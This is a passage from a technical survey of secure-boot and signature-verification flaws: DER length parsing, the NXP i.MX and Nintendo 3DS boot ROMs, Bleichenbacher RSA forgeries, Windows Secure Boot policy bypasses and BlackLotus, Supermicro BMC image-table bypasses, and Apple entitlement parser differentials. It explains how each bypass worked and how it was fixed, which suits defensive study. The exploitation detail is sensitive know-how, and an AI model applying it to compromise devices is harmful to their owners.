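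Lengths also nest, because a sequence contains items with lengths of their own. Kaliski, Bonnell and colleagues (2026), in *A Layman's Guide to a Subset of ASN.1, BER, and DER*, describe a private key for ML-DSA-44, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. One form of this key begins with 30 82 0a 26, a sequence of 2,598 bytes. It holds a 32-byte seed with 2 bytes of tag and length, and a 2,560-byte expanded key with 4 bytes of tag and length:

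(2 + 32) + (4 + 2,560) = 2,598 bytes

If an attacker changes the inner length from 2,560 to 60,000 but leaves the outer length unchanged, a parser that checks only the outer length will read far past the end of the file. Let's Encrypt's guide warns programmers not to fully trust the lengths they decode.

Optional fields can also make an encoding ambiguous. If a sequence has two optional numbers, x and y, the bytes 30 03 02 01 09 hold a single number, 9, but don't show whether it is x or y. Giving x and y different tags prevents this, but the parser still has to handle every combination of present and missing fields.

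BER also lets a program write the length 9 as 09, 81 09 or 82 00 09, but DER permits only the first. If a parser accepts all three, an attacker can choose the value of every spare byte it ignores. Some newer formats also allow alternatives. For example, an ML-DSA-44 private key may contain the seed, the expanded key or both, so a parser that accepts both needs a rule for handling a mismatch.

Programs have misinterpreted text fields in certificates. DER records the length of each piece of text, whereas C programs usually treat a zero byte as the end. The owner of evil.com could once get some certificate authorities to issue a certificate for the name "example.com\0.evil.com", where \0 is a zero byte. Software that checked certificates stopped reading the name at the zero byte and accepted the certificate as valid for example.com.

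### What a device reads before it can verify anything

An X.509 certificate consists of a body, the name of a signature algorithm, and a signature over the body. The body contains the holder's name and public key, a serial number, dates and optional extensions. Before a device uses the certificate to check other signatures, it must check the certificate's own signature. To do that, it has to parse unverified bytes to find where the body ends, which algorithm the signer used and where the signature starts.

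The issuer's public key usually comes from another certificate, so the chain has to start from something outside the files. Delugré and Arce (2017) explain that on NXP's i.MX chips, the boot image supplies the root public keys and the boot ROM compares their hash with a value stored in fuses on the chip. A fuse can be set only once, so an attacker can't substitute other root keys.

A device can verify a certificate's signature before parsing most of the certificate. It can follow the outermost lengths, hash the body as plain bytes, check the signature, and only then read names and extensions. Many programs instead parse the whole certificate into an internal form first and verify it afterwards. In those programs, an attacker can reach every part of the certificate parser without a valid signature.

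### The overflow that NXP could not patch

The boot ROM in NXP's i.MX chips, which are used in cars, industrial equipment and consumer electronics, parsed the whole certificate before verifying its signature. Guillaume Delugré and Kévin Szkudłapski of Quarkslab found a flaw in the parser, CVE-2017-7932, by analysing the ROM's compiled code.

The error was in the code for an extension called keyUsage, which states what a key may be used for. The extension consists of nine yes-or-no bits, so two bytes are enough. The ROM handled it as follows:

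1. It set aside 4 bytes on the stack for the result.
2. It called a library function that copies a string of bits of any length.
3. The function copied everything in the certificate's keyUsage field.
4. The ROM checked that the copied data was no longer than 4 bytes.

By step 4, a longer string had already overwritten the neighbouring memory, including the address where the processor would continue. The library's function allowed callers to avoid this by calling it once to get the required size, reserving that much memory, and calling it again to make the copy. The ROM's programmers left out the first call. NXP's ROM checked the length only after copying the data, whereas GRUB's tokenizer checked it first but copied the data regardless.

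An attacker could deliver the certificate in an altered boot image, or through a recovery mode that accepts an image over USB or a serial port. The researchers confirmed the flaw with a working attack on a locked development board. They also found an error in the recovery mode's check that a write would stay within permitted memory. The ROM code treated the size in bytes as a size in bits and divided it by eight, so for a write of 8,000 bytes, it would have checked only the first 1,000.

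*NXP i.MX Product Family* (2017), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists 18 chip models and series with the certificate flaw and states that no software workaround exists. NXP corrected the ROM in new versions of the silicon, but the chips it had already sold kept the flaw. The advisory recommends blocking access to the recovery ports, and on two models product manufacturers can disable the ports by setting a fuse.

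CISA treats the flaw as one that requires physical access and gives it a severity score of only 6.0. That assessment fits an attack through the recovery port, but an attacker can also exploit the flaw with an altered boot image, even when the port is closed. If a device's operating system can write to the storage that holds the boot image, an attacker who has taken over the operating system could probably use the flaw to regain control at every restart.

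Quarkslab reported both flaws on 1 September 2016 and published the details on 19 July 2017. No patch was coming, but NXP wanted its customers to have time to protect their products in other ways. When US officials asked for a further 60 days, Quarkslab at first objected because thousands of subscribers to a private list would already have the advisory. It agreed to a delay after NXP showed that it had notified its customers.

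### AMD's firmware TPM

A similar overflow in an AMD processor was easier to fix because the code was in updatable firmware. The security processor that starts AMD's main cores can also act as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). *AMD PSP fTPM Remote Code Execution* (Cohen, 2018) describes an overflow in how this firmware TPM read its endorsement key certificate, which is used to verify the TPM's identity. AI accelerators use certificates for a related purpose, to prove which firmware they are running.

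The TPM parsed the certificate when software asked it to create a primary key. It read nested length fields and copied the contents to the stack without checking that they fitted. Cohen, a Google researcher, had no AMD hardware, so he ran the function in an emulator and confirmed that a crafted certificate could give an attacker full control of it. As far as he knew, the security processor had none of the usual defences against memory corruption.

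Most TPM makers reuse reference code from the TPM specification. Cohen focused on the parts that AMD wrote itself, so his finding doesn't show that the reference code was safer.

The word "remote" in the advisory's title caused some alarm. In a clarification reproduced by Firmware Security, Cohen said he meant running code on the TPM, and that an attacker would still need local access to the computer. AMD told The Register that the attacker would have to access the motherboard and modify its flash chip (*Security hole in AMD CPUs' hidden secure processor revealed ahead of patches*, 2018). Dino Dai Zovi of security company Capsule8 thought privileged access to the running machine might also be enough. Either way, the attacker could then obtain the keys that the TPM protects.

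Cohen reported the flaw on 28 September 2017, and AMD had a fix ten weeks later. The details became public on 3 January 2018, after Google's 90-day deadline had passed but before computer makers had released their updates. AMD planned to patch only a limited number of firmware versions.

### Why Arm's standard code was not exploitable

Trusted Firmware-A is open-source boot code for Arm processors, which chip makers adapt for their own products. Its *Advisory TFV-10 (CVE-2022-47630)* describes two certificate-handling errors that affected versions 1.2 to 2.8. Demi Marie Obenour of Invisible Things Lab reported them in December 2022.

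The code reads each certificate in two stages. One function checks the overall structure, and another later fetches individual extensions, such as the hash of the next program. The second function ignored errors because its developers assumed that the first had already ruled them out. But the first function let a length run to the end of the certificate's body, while the second only let it run to the end of the extension. A length that passed the first check could therefore fail the second, and the code would continue from the wrong position and could read memory beyond the end of the certificate.

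The other error was in the code for a rollback counter, a number that stops a device from accepting an older signed version of its software. This code could read up to 6 bytes past the end of its buffer.

Attackers could not exploit either error in the project's own code, because every standard configuration checks the certificate's signature before it fetches an extension. Only someone with the signing key could supply a malformed extension that the device would read, and that person could already sign a malicious program. Neither error could corrupt memory, because both only read it.

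A chip maker's modified version could still be vulnerable. The advisory gives the example of a version that checks the rollback counter before the signature. That order would let anyone who could supply a certificate reach the faulty code. A chip maker might choose it because comparing two numbers is much quicker than verifying a signature, and the code contains no warning that its safety depends on the order of the checks.

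### Letting the certificate choose the curve

A parser that never reads or writes out of bounds can still accept a certificate it should reject. Texas Instruments' *DMSC Secure Boot ROM*, an entry in the company's list of known chip faults, describes a boot ROM that did this with elliptic-curve keys.

Elliptic-curve signatures use a curve and a fixed starting point on it. The public key is the private key multiplied by the starting point, using a kind of multiplication that nobody knows how to reverse in practice. Ordinary multiplication is easy to reverse and so gives no security, but it can illustrate the fault. With a starting point of 4 and a private key of 3, the public key is 12. If an attacker can change the starting point to 6, a private key of 2 gives the same public key (2 × 6 = 12). A device that identifies its trusted signer only by the number 12 can't tell the attacker from the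 signer.

Programs normally avoid this by building in the details of a few standard curves, so that a certificate only has to name one. To save memory, Texas Instruments had the boot ROM take the details from the certificate, which the internet standard for these keys does not permit. The company calls the fault a potential vulnerability and advises customers to use RSA root keys, which involve no curve. One of its fault lists marks all three versions of the silicon as affected. Another (Texas Instruments, 2020, revised December 2024) includes the same fault for the DRA821U processors.

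Windows had a closely related flaw, CVE-2020-0601, which the NSA discovered and reported to Microsoft. It affected Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016 and 2019, according to the NSA's *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020). Windows checked a certificate's public key but not the elliptic curve parameters that came with it, as Positive Technologies' *PT-2020-1289 · Microsoft+1 · Crypt32.Dll+3* (2020) explains. This let an attacker make malware appear to come from a trusted publisher.

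Microsoft and the NSA gave few details, but Böck's *Vulnerability in Windows allows certificate forgery with elliptic curves* reports that cryptographers soon understood the flaw and wrote demonstrations. Windows users could install an update, whereas Texas Instruments could only advise product makers to choose a different kind of root key. That advice is little help for a product that has already left the factory with an elliptic-curve key in its fuses.

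### Signatures with room for extra bytes

RSA signatures contain a small piece of DER as well, so some programs put a DER parser inside the signature check. An RSA signature is as long as the key, whereas a hash is much shorter. The common PKCS#1 version 1.5 standard fills the gap with padding, so that the signer applies the private key to a block like this:

00 01 FF FF … FF 00 | hash algorithm, in DER | hash

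The verifier applies the public key to the signature to recover a block, then compares the hash in the block with one it computes from the file. At a cryptography conference in August 2006, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some programs did not check that the block ended after the hash. Finney (2006) wrote up the short talk in *Bleichenbacher's RSA signature forgery based on implementation error* so that other developers could check their code.

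The forgery works against keys with a public exponent of 3, for which verification means cubing the signature. Suppose the correct block is 17, but the verifier accepts any number that begins with 17. Since 12³ = 1,728, a forger can submit 12 as the signature without the private key. This would fail if the verifier accepted only 17, because no whole number has a cube of 17. In Bleichenbacher's example, the key had 3,072 bits and the forger could put anything in the last 2,072 bits of the block. Chau (2019) points out in *A Decade After Bleichenbacher ’06, RSA Signature Forgery Still Works* that longer keys, though normally safer, give the forger more bits to fill freely.

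Developers fixed the programs known to have the flaw, and researchers kept finding variants:

| Year | Software | What the verifier failed to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | NSS, Mozilla's cryptographic library, among others | Bytes after the hash |
| 2014 | NSS again ("BERserk") | The first bytes of an overlong length |
| 2016 | python-rsa | Whether the padding bytes were FF |
| 2018 | Openswan | Whether the padding bytes were FF |
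| 2018 | strongSwan | Extra bytes within the algorithm details |
| 2018 | axTLS | Bytes after the hash, and most of the algorithm details |

Mozilla's notice on the 2006 flaw, which Vulners reproduces, confirms that NSS was vulnerable. Another flaw, BERserk, appeared in the same library eight years later and affected Firefox and Chrome. CERT Coordination Center's *Mozilla Network Security Services (NSS) fails to properly verify RSA signatures* (2014) traces BERserk to a parser that accepted BER where it should have required DER.

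The parser stored each length in a 4- or 8-byte variable and did not check for overflow. If a signature gave a length in six bytes, say AA BB 00 00 00 14, a 4-byte variable kept only 00 00 00 14, which is 20. The parser ignored AA and BB, so a forger could set them to anything, and could get more such bytes by using a longer length field. According to ImperialViolet's *PKCS#1 signature validation* (2014), Brian Smith noticed the overflow after Antoine Delignat-Lavaud drew attention to a different weakness in the same code. Intel's researchers independently reported the overflow a little later.

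Smith also reported in Mozilla's bug tracker that NSS did not enforce the minimum of eight padding bytes. The report stayed open for about six years.

Chau and his colleagues tested 15 programs with a technique for finding which input bytes affect a program's decisions. Six were too lenient, and the team obtained CVE numbers for flaws in three of them. One of the six was mbedTLS, the library that Trusted Firmware-A uses to parse certificates. mbedTLS accepted several values for a length, though the team found no practical forgery.

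General-purpose parsers are often written to recover what they can from imperfect input. Chau suggests that developers applied this rule, which is sensible for such parsers, to signature checks as well. A signature check should fail on imperfect input.

The verifier already has the hash and the algorithm, so it can build the one correct block and compare every byte instead of parsing the block it received. According to Finney's *Why the exponent 3 error happened*, the encryption programs PGP and GnuPG escaped the 2006 flaw because they compared the algorithm details with a fixed string. OpenSSL switched to comparing whole blocks in 2016, and the standard had always required this method, according to the commit message in OpenSSL's *master update*. The rest of a certificate still needs a carefully written or mathematically verified parser, because the device can't construct the expected contents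 in advance.

### One signature for any firmware on the Nintendo 3DS

The Nintendo 3DS, a handheld games console, combined lenient padding with a missing length check in its boot ROM. The ROM was supposed to start only firmware that Nintendo had signed. Scire, Mears and colleagues (2018), in *Attacking the Nintendo 3DS Boot ROMs*, describe three errors in its signature parser, which Nintendo had written itself:

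- The ROM accepted a type of padding meant for encrypted messages, which does not have to consist of FF bytes.
- It did not require the padding to fill the block.
- It did not check that the DER lengths stayed inside the block.

The missing length check was the most serious flaw. The parser used lengths in the signature to find the signed hash, so a signature with suitable lengths could direct it past the end of the block, to the place where the ROM had just stored its own hash of the firmware. The ROM then compared that hash with itself, so the check always passed, and a single such signature would work for any firmware.

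Finding such a signature still meant trying random ones until the ROM accepted the resulting block. Because the ROM checked padding leniently, it accepted about one block in 2^43 (8.8 trillion). If it had checked every byte, only one of roughly 2^2048 possible blocks would have been correct for a given piece of firmware, and no search could have succeeded. Using a few desktop computers with fast graphics cards and two rented cloud servers, the researchers found working signatures for all six of the console's key types in about nine days.

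The researchers could not read the part of the ROM that contained the parser, so they recovered fragments of erased factory firmware from lightly used consoles and found a similar parser with the same errors. The firmware on retail consoles had strict padding checks from its first version. Nintendo had evidently noticed the problem after finalising the ROM but before releasing the console, and corrected the parser in the firmware. That could not protect the console, because the faulty ROM controlled which firmware would run.

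3dbrew's *3DS System Flaws*, a list kept by enthusiasts, credits a researcher called derrek with finding the flaw in July 2015. It records that the later New 3DS had the same boot ROM and that no hardware version fixed the flaw.

The people attacking the 3DS were often its owners, who wanted to run their own software. Like the operator of an AI chip under a restrictive policy, they had physical access to the device and no time limit.

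### A limit that was too strict

Parsers can also violate a standard by rejecting valid input. X.509 certificates may have serial numbers of up to 20 bytes, but Microchip's *Secure Boot Mode* warns that one of the company's boot ROMs allows only 16, and tells customers not to use certificates with longer ones. This fault doesn't help an attacker, because it only makes the ROM reject valid certificates. At worst, a manufacturer has to obtain new certificates before its products will start.

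Faults that make a parser too strict are also easier to find, because a genuine certificate fails and somebody investigates. A parser that is too lenient accepts every genuine certificate, so tests reveal the fault only if they include certificates the device should refuse. Tests that used only valid files would not have caught the errors in the NXP and Nintendo ROMs.

### Are certificate-parser flaws becoming rarer?

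Signature checks in the most widely used libraries have improved, but the evidence does not show the same for boot ROMs. Chau's team did not find OpenSSL or Google's BoringSSL too lenient, and the flaws it did find were mostly in smaller libraries that fewer people examine. Boot ROMs probably resemble those smaller libraries, because NXP and Nintendo both wrote their own parsers and kept the code private.

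Counting CVEs by year would not settle the question. The flaw in how old shims read the length of a signature has a 2026 CVE number, although the shim project fixed it about ten years earlier. The Texas Instruments and Microchip faults appear in chip errata lists without CVE numbers of their own. The Texas Instruments (2020) list, revised in February 2025, includes another certificate fault, present in all three versions of the chip, in which the secure ROM panics when certificate information is missing.

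As with GRUB, the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look. Boot ROMs are hard to examine because a researcher usually has to extract the code from a chip first, so a ROM with no reported flaws may be one that nobody has examined. Any improvement will reach devices slowly, because changing the parser in a boot ROM requires replacing the hardware.

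## Signed policies and manifests that were misread

The Nintendo and Texas Instruments boot ROMs could accept files that no trusted party had signed. Products from Microsoft, Supermicro and Apple have failed differently, by correctly verifying a genuine signature and then allowing something the signer had never approved. These flaws were errors in interpreting the signed data and involved no memory corruption.

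### A partial policy that older Windows software accepted as complete

Most PC owners can turn Secure Boot off, but Microsoft locked it on for some devices, such as Windows RT tablets, Windows phones and the HoloLens headset. Engineers who develop or refurbish these devices sometimes need looser checks, so Microsoft provided Secure Boot policies. These are signed files that change the rules enforced by the Windows boot manager, the first Windows program that the firmware starts.

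slipstream (2016), a pseudonymous researcher who studied the policies with a colleague called my123, describes each one as a binary file inside a signed ASN.1 structure. The boot manager reads it early in the start-up process from a firmware variable that the running operating system can't change. The policy can override the Boot Configuration Data (BCD), a file of start-up settings that serves the same purpose as grub.cfg and that an administrator can edit. One BCD setting turns on test signing, which lets the machine run programs signed with a developer's own certificate.

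On any machine without a valid policy of its own, the boot manager used a built-in default policy that blocked test signing. Microsoft also signed policies that allowed test signing, but each had to contain the ID of a single device, and the boot manager refused a policy with the wrong ID.

While developing version 1607 of Windows 10, Microsoft introduced supplemental policies. A supplemental policy contains extra settings, which the boot manager merges into a base policy if conditions in the file are met. The supplemental policies had no device ID and no rules about BCD settings, because Microsoft meant them to work only alongside a base policy.

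Earlier boot managers had no code for merging policies. If an attacker stored a supplemental policy where a base policy belonged, an older boot manager handled it as follows:

1. It checked the signature, which was genuine.
2. It looked for a device ID. The file had none, so there was no mismatch.
3. It ignored the merging conditions, which it did not recognise.
4. It treated the file as the machine's whole policy and did not load the default one.
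5. It allowed test signing, because the file contained no rule against it.

The attacker could then start a boot program signed with a certificate of their own. The same file was harmless in one position and dangerous in another:

| Policy | Where it works | Test signing |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy in the boot manager | Any device without another policy | Blocked |
| Unlocking policy | The one device whose ID it contains | Allowed |
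| Supplemental policy, merged as intended | Devices that meet its conditions | Depends on the base policy |
| Supplemental policy, loaded by itself | Any device whose boot manager accepts it | Allowed |

Microsoft's signature made the mistake worse. An attacker only had to copy a file that Microsoft had signed, and because the file contained no device ID, the same copy worked on many devices. Because the signature was valid, Microsoft could stop the file only by revoking it.

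The researchers called the policies "golden keys", and Redmondmag's *Windows PC Secure Boot Compromise* (2016) repeated the phrase. But no private key had leaked, so attackers could not sign their own policies. The researcher slipstream also used the case to argue against government demands for a built-in way around encryption. The comparison is fair in one respect, because Microsoft had built an exception for its own use and then lost control of it.

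Microsoft disputed how many machines were at risk. In a statement in Tom's Hardware's *'Secure Boot'-Enabled Windows Devices May Be Permanently Vulnerable* (2016), it said that the technique did not apply to desktop or enterprise PCs and required both physical access and administrator rights. But in its July security bulletin (2016), Microsoft listed ordinary editions of Windows 8.1, Windows 10 and Windows Server as affected and said that either kind of access was enough. The statement may have referred only to the researchers' published method, which my123 had tested on a Surface RT tablet. The bulletin is the better guide to which machines needed the update.

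### Two patches that older boot managers undermined

The researchers contacted Microsoft in March or April 2016. According to slipstream, the company at first declined to fix the flaw, then changed its mind and paid a bounty.

The first patch, for CVE-2016-3287, came out on 12 July and put most of the affected policies on a block list. Boot managers from version 1511 and earlier did not check this list when they loaded a policy. slipstream also found that Microsoft had added a test to the version 1607 boot manager to reject any supplemental policy stored in place of a base policy. This test addressed the cause, but an attacker could avoid it by replacing the boot manager with an older one, which still had a valid signature.

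Microsoft therefore had to revoke old boot managers as well. Its second patch, for CVE-2016-3320, followed on 9 August and blocked the affected boot managers, according to Microsoft (2016). The researcher slipstream listed 64 hashes that the patch seemed to add to the dbx and compared them with several boot managers. None matched, but slipstream admitted that he might have compared the wrong hash. In any case, Microsoft could not block every old boot manager without disabling installation disks, recovery partitions and backups.

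A third patch, in November, was probably another attempt to fix the same problem. Microsoft's bulletin (2016) does not mention the earlier flaws, but it describes almost the same consequences and says that the update revoked "affected boot policies in the firmware". The level of protection depended on the machine's firmware, and some owners needed an update from the manufacturer to get the stronger protection.

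### A memory setting that removed the policy

The Windows boot manager passes the Secure Boot policy to the next boot program by leaving a copy in memory. In 2022 Microsoft patched CVE-2022-21894 (Baton Drop), which let an attacker remove that copy.

The BCD setting truncatememory makes a boot program ignore all memory above a chosen address. It lets developers test how Windows behaves on a machine with less memory. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) explains that the vulnerable programs applied this setting before they read the policy. If the policy was above the chosen address, the program could not find it and continued without it. The program then accepted BCD settings that the policy would have blocked, such as test signing.

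Neither setting is enough for an attack by itself:

| BCD settings | Does the program find the policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test signing | Yes | The policy blocks test signing |
| A memory limit below the policy | No | The usual signature checks still apply |
| Both | No | The program allows test signing |

The policy restricted the settings that plainly affected signature checks. A memory limit has no obvious connection to those checks, but it could cancel the restriction on a setting that did affect them. The BCD allows many such combinations because developers and support staff need to start Windows in unusual ways.

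GRUB had a similar flaw in its cutmem command, which removes ranges of addresses from the memory GRUB uses. Tenable's *CVE-2020-27779* records that the command ignored Secure Boot's restrictions in versions before 2.06, so an attacker who understood GRUB's memory layout might have used it to bypass them.

Microsoft's patch made most Windows boot programs stop if Secure Boot was on and they could not find a policy. Microsoft later applied the same principle to a policy that blocks old boot managers. An owner can lock that policy in place, and if somebody then removes it, the boot manager will not start.

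### BlackLotus and the unrevoked boot programs

Microsoft released the Baton Drop patch in January 2022 but did not revoke the unpatched boot programs. A working demonstration of the flaw became public that August. By 6 October, somebody was advertising a bootkit that exploited the flaw, BlackLotus, on criminal forums for $5,000. When ESET published its analysis on 1 March 2023, BlackLotus still worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines because it brought its own copies of the unpatched programs. ESET called this the first publicly known use of the flaw in real attacks, though it had found few samples.

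BlackLotus needed administrator rights to install itself. It exploited the flaw only once, to add its author's key to shim's list of owner-enrolled keys. A genuine shim then started the bootkit at every boot, as one later did with Bootkitty. ESET thought the author had probably adapted the public demonstration without needing to understand it in depth. A meaning error can be easier to reuse than memory corruption, because the attacker does not have to adjust the exploit to the layout of a particular firmware build.

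Microsoft's efforts to revoke the old boot managers have gone through several stages, which Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) sets out:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | First protections, which owners had to switch on by hand |
| April 2024 | Option to revoke the 2011 certificate behind all the earlier boot managers, instead of listing vulnerable ones |
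| July 2024 | Option to store a minimum version number in the firmware |

The version number works much like SBAT, with the boot manager checking its own number against the stored minimum. As of August 2026, more than four years after the original patch, owners still had to opt in to these protections, and Microsoft had not set a date for making them compulsory. Some combinations of firmware and software could not yet accept the changes.

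### A firmware image that told the verifier what to check

Supermicro's servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that administrators use to monitor, control and update the server, even when the server is off. Malicious BMC firmware can therefore give an attacker lasting control of the machine, whatever operating system the owner installs.

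The BMC verifies a firmware image before installing it. The Hacker News (2025) describes three steps:

1. The BMC takes Supermicro's public key from its current firmware.
2. It reads a table in the new image to find the signed parts and computes a hash of them.
3. It uses the public key to check the signature against that hash.

In the first flaw in the series, CVE-2024-10237, the BMC trusted the table at step 2 before verifying anything. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) credits NVIDIA's security researchers with finding it. Supermicro disclosed the flaw in January 2025, and Binarly's scans found hundreds of affected products. An attacker needed administrator rights on the server or on the BMC's web panel.

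The BMC joined the listed parts together and hashed the result, so the hash did not depend on where the parts were stored. A simplified image with four positions shows why this mattered:

| | Genuine image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | Bootloader | Bootloader |
| Position 2 | Kernel | Attacker's kernel |
| Position 3 | Files | Files |
| Position 4 | Empty | Genuine kernel |
| Signed positions, according to the table | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 3 |
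| Data that the BMC hashes | Bootloader, kernel, files | Bootloader, kernel, files |
| Kernel that the BMC later runs | Genuine kernel | Attacker's kernel |

Both columns produce the same hash, so the original signature matches both images. The arithmetic is correct, and Supermicro signed every byte that went into the hash.

In the real image, the table was also inside one of the signed parts, so the signature check should have caught any change to it. But the BMC found the table by searching the image for a marker, and used the first match. An attacker could put a new table earlier in the image and keep the genuine one after it. The BMC would then follow the attacker's table while hashing Supermicro's.

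The same table-reading code also had two ordinary buffer overflows, CVE-2024-10238 and CVE-2024-10239. Supermicro fixed each by adding a check on a number, but needed three attempts to fix the flaw in how the code interpreted the table.

### Why the Supermicro fixes kept failing

Supermicro's first fix allowed the table to list parts only at certain positions and specified which ones had to count as signed. This blocked the attack that NVIDIA had reported, but the BMC still used the first table it found. Binarly got around the fix with a table that had a single entry. The entry had a permitted name and position, and it covered all the genuine signed content, which the researchers had placed there in one block. That left the real bootloader's position free for other code.

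Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* gives this bypass, CVE-2025-7937, a severity score of 7.2 and shows that Supermicro received the report on 29 May 2025 and disclosed the flaw on 17 September. Binarly found a related flaw, CVE-2025-6198, in boards that kept their table at a fixed position, where an attacker could still rewrite the entries.

*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how the next fixes failed too. In both designs, the BMC now required the table to be at its usual position and to list a part that included that position. Supermicro evidently wanted to ensure that the signature covered the table. But a one-byte entry met the requirement, and in the design that marked each part as signed or unsigned, that entry could be unsigned. On the board Ivanov tested, Supermicro had also removed the first fix's checks, so attackers could add their own entries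 again. The two bypasses became CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007.

| Fix for | What the BMC began to check | What it still did not check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | Positions and signed status of the listed parts | Whether it was using the genuine table |
| CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 | Position of the table, and whether an entry touched it | Whether the signature covered the whole table |
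| CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007 | Whether the table in use was the signed one, or whether every entry had a permitted position | Ivanov found no further bypass |

Each failed fix blocked the latest reported attack method without ensuring that the table was trustworthy. The final fix, released in January 2026, does ensure this for the design that searches for a marker. The BMC now requires the table's part of the image to be at the expected position, to have its full size and to count as signed, so altering the table changes the hash. For the fixed-position design, Supermicro cut the permitted positions to two, which leaves an attacker no room to move the important parts.

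Ivanov considers the flaws fixed but raises two concerns. The first is that Supermicro still uses the same signing keys, so the signatures on old, vulnerable firmware remain valid. The new code rejects those images only because their parts are in positions it no longer allows, not because it checks their version. The second is that one board's new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, so an attacker with full control of that system could skip it. The earlier check ran in a more protected environment.

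Supermicro already had a simpler design on another board, the X12STL-F. Binarly found that the list of signed regions on that board was written into the verifier's code, so an attacker can't change the list by supplying a different image.

### Apple's four parsers

The Apple case is in the operating system, not the boot chain, but it involves a signed list of a program's permissions, which Apple calls entitlements. An iPhone app normally runs in a sandbox that blocks access to other apps' data and most system services. Entitlements can open parts of that sandbox or remove it.

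When a developer signs an app to test it on a phone, the signature covers a list of entitlements that the developer wrote. Apple signs a separate file, the provisioning profile, which states the entitlements that the developer may use. Because Apple does not sign the developer's list, the phone must compare it with the profile and reject the app if the list includes an entitlement that the profile does not allow. *Psychic Paper* (Siguza, 2020) reports that more than a thousand entitlements exist and that an ordinary profile allows very few.

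Apple stored entitlements in XML, a text format that surrounds each item with tags. iOS had at least four XML parsers. The system process amfid used one to compare the app's list with the profile. The kernel and other system services used different parsers later, when the app tried to do something that needed permission.

All the parsers interpreted valid XML the same way but could interpret slightly malformed XML differently. Siguza wrote a comment, which is text that parsers should ignore, and punctuated it incorrectly. One parser treated the comment as ending as soon as it started, while another treated it as continuing. As a result, amfid found no forbidden entitlements, but the kernel found several and granted them. Both read the same bytes, so checking the signature again would not have revealed the difference.

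The flaw let an app leave the sandbox and read the user's data, though it did not by itself give control of the kernel. Siguza found it in early 2017 and used it privately for more than three years. The mistake was spread across the parsers, and Siguza called it "a system-spanning design flaw". Someone reviewing one parser might have noticed that it tolerated bad punctuation, but would have had no reason to think this dangerous.

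Apple's fix, in a test version of iOS 13.5, added another parser. The system compares its result with those of two existing parsers and stops the app if the results differ. Apps can still contain the unusual punctuation, as long as they hide nothing there.

### The same problem after the move to DER

From iOS 15, Apple's systems checked for entitlements in DER, the strict binary format used in certificates. A small library handled them, and the kernel and ordinary processes appeared to use the same code. Fratric (2023), a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team, reviewed the library, fuzzed it for memory corruption, and told his colleagues, "There are no vulnerabilities here".

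Fratric found one while trying to make two lists of entitlements with the same hash by exploiting a weakness in SHA-1, an old hash function that Apple still accepted. A colleague pointed out that the plan would fail because DER items have nested lengths, which would no longer agree. It could work only if the parser ignored the outer length, so Fratric looked at how the library handled it.

The library had at least three separate pieces of code for moving through the list. Each entitlement is a DER sequence that should contain a name and a value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sequence has 60 bytes of contents, but its name and value take up only 35:

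| Code | Where it looks for the next entitlement | What it does with the other 25 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the provisioning profile | After byte 60, at the end of the sequence | Skips them |
| Kernel's search for a particular entitlement | After byte 35, at the end of the value | Reads them as another entitlement |

An attacker could put a forbidden entitlement in those 25 bytes. The comparison with Apple's profile would miss it, but the kernel would find it when the app asked for permission. A third piece of code, which checked that the list was in alphabetical order, also read the hidden entry, so the attacker had to choose names that kept the order. This was easy because the permitted names came early in the alphabet.

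On macOS, Fratric used the flaw, CVE-2022-42855, to call a function for managing kernel extensions that even the most privileged user should not be able to call. He did not build a complete attack. His attempts on iOS 16.1 failed because Apple had already removed the flaw from its newest systems, apparently by accident, while reorganising the code. In December 2022 Apple fixed the older systems and added a check to the newer ones that each sequence contains only a name and a value.

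DER gives each value only one encoding, but programs can still misread it. A sequence with an extra item can be valid DER. Apple had its own rule that an entitlement must have exactly two items, but the library did not enforce it.

### Four causes and the checks that address them

These cases have different causes, and most have a close relative among the flaws in bootloaders, boot ROMs and phones:

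| Cause | Main case | Related case | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version confusion | Windows supplemental policies | Old shims that ignore SBAT | Refuse a policy with an unfamiliar type or conditions |
| Interacting options | Baton Drop | GRUB's cutmem command | Stop if the policy is missing |
| Self-described coverage | Supermicro's image table | Nintendo 3DS signatures that chose where to find the hash | Confirm that the signature covers the table in use and all the code that will run |
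| Disagreeing parsers | Apple entitlements | Android Master Key | Parse once, or refuse the file if two results differ |

The list is incomplete. Shim's misreading of 65538 as 2 was also a meaning error, but it came from a number too large for its variable.

Version confusion is hard to prevent because the check has to be in the older software, which was written before the new kind of file existed. The early Windows boot managers would have needed a rule to refuse any policy element they did not recognise. With such a rule, even a harmless addition makes a new policy unusable on old devices. X.509 offers a compromise for certificates by letting the issuer mark an extension as critical. Software that does not recognise a critical extension must reject the certificate. Microsoft could also have signed supplemental policies with a separate certificate that older boot managers did not trust.

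A safer default would also have helped. The older boot managers allowed test signing when the policy had no rule about it. If they had allowed it only when a policy explicitly permitted it, a supplemental policy loaded by itself would not have unlocked anything. Baton Drop relied on a similar default, in which a missing policy meant no restrictions.

Testing every combination of interacting options soon becomes impractical. A boot program with 50 settings has 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs to test, not counting groups of three or the different values each setting can take. Refusing to continue without a policy is more practical, because it works no matter which setting removed the policy. Reading the policy before applying any unsigned settings would also have prevented Baton Drop. Neither measure helps if two options conflict while the policy stays in place, so reducing the number of options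 is still worthwhile.

To avoid relying on an image's own description of what its signature covers, the verifier should take the list of signed parts from its own code or from data it has already verified. A fixed list makes updates less flexible, because a manufacturer must update the verifier before rearranging its firmware. Signing the whole image as one block removes the need for a list, but machine-specific settings must then be stored elsewhere.

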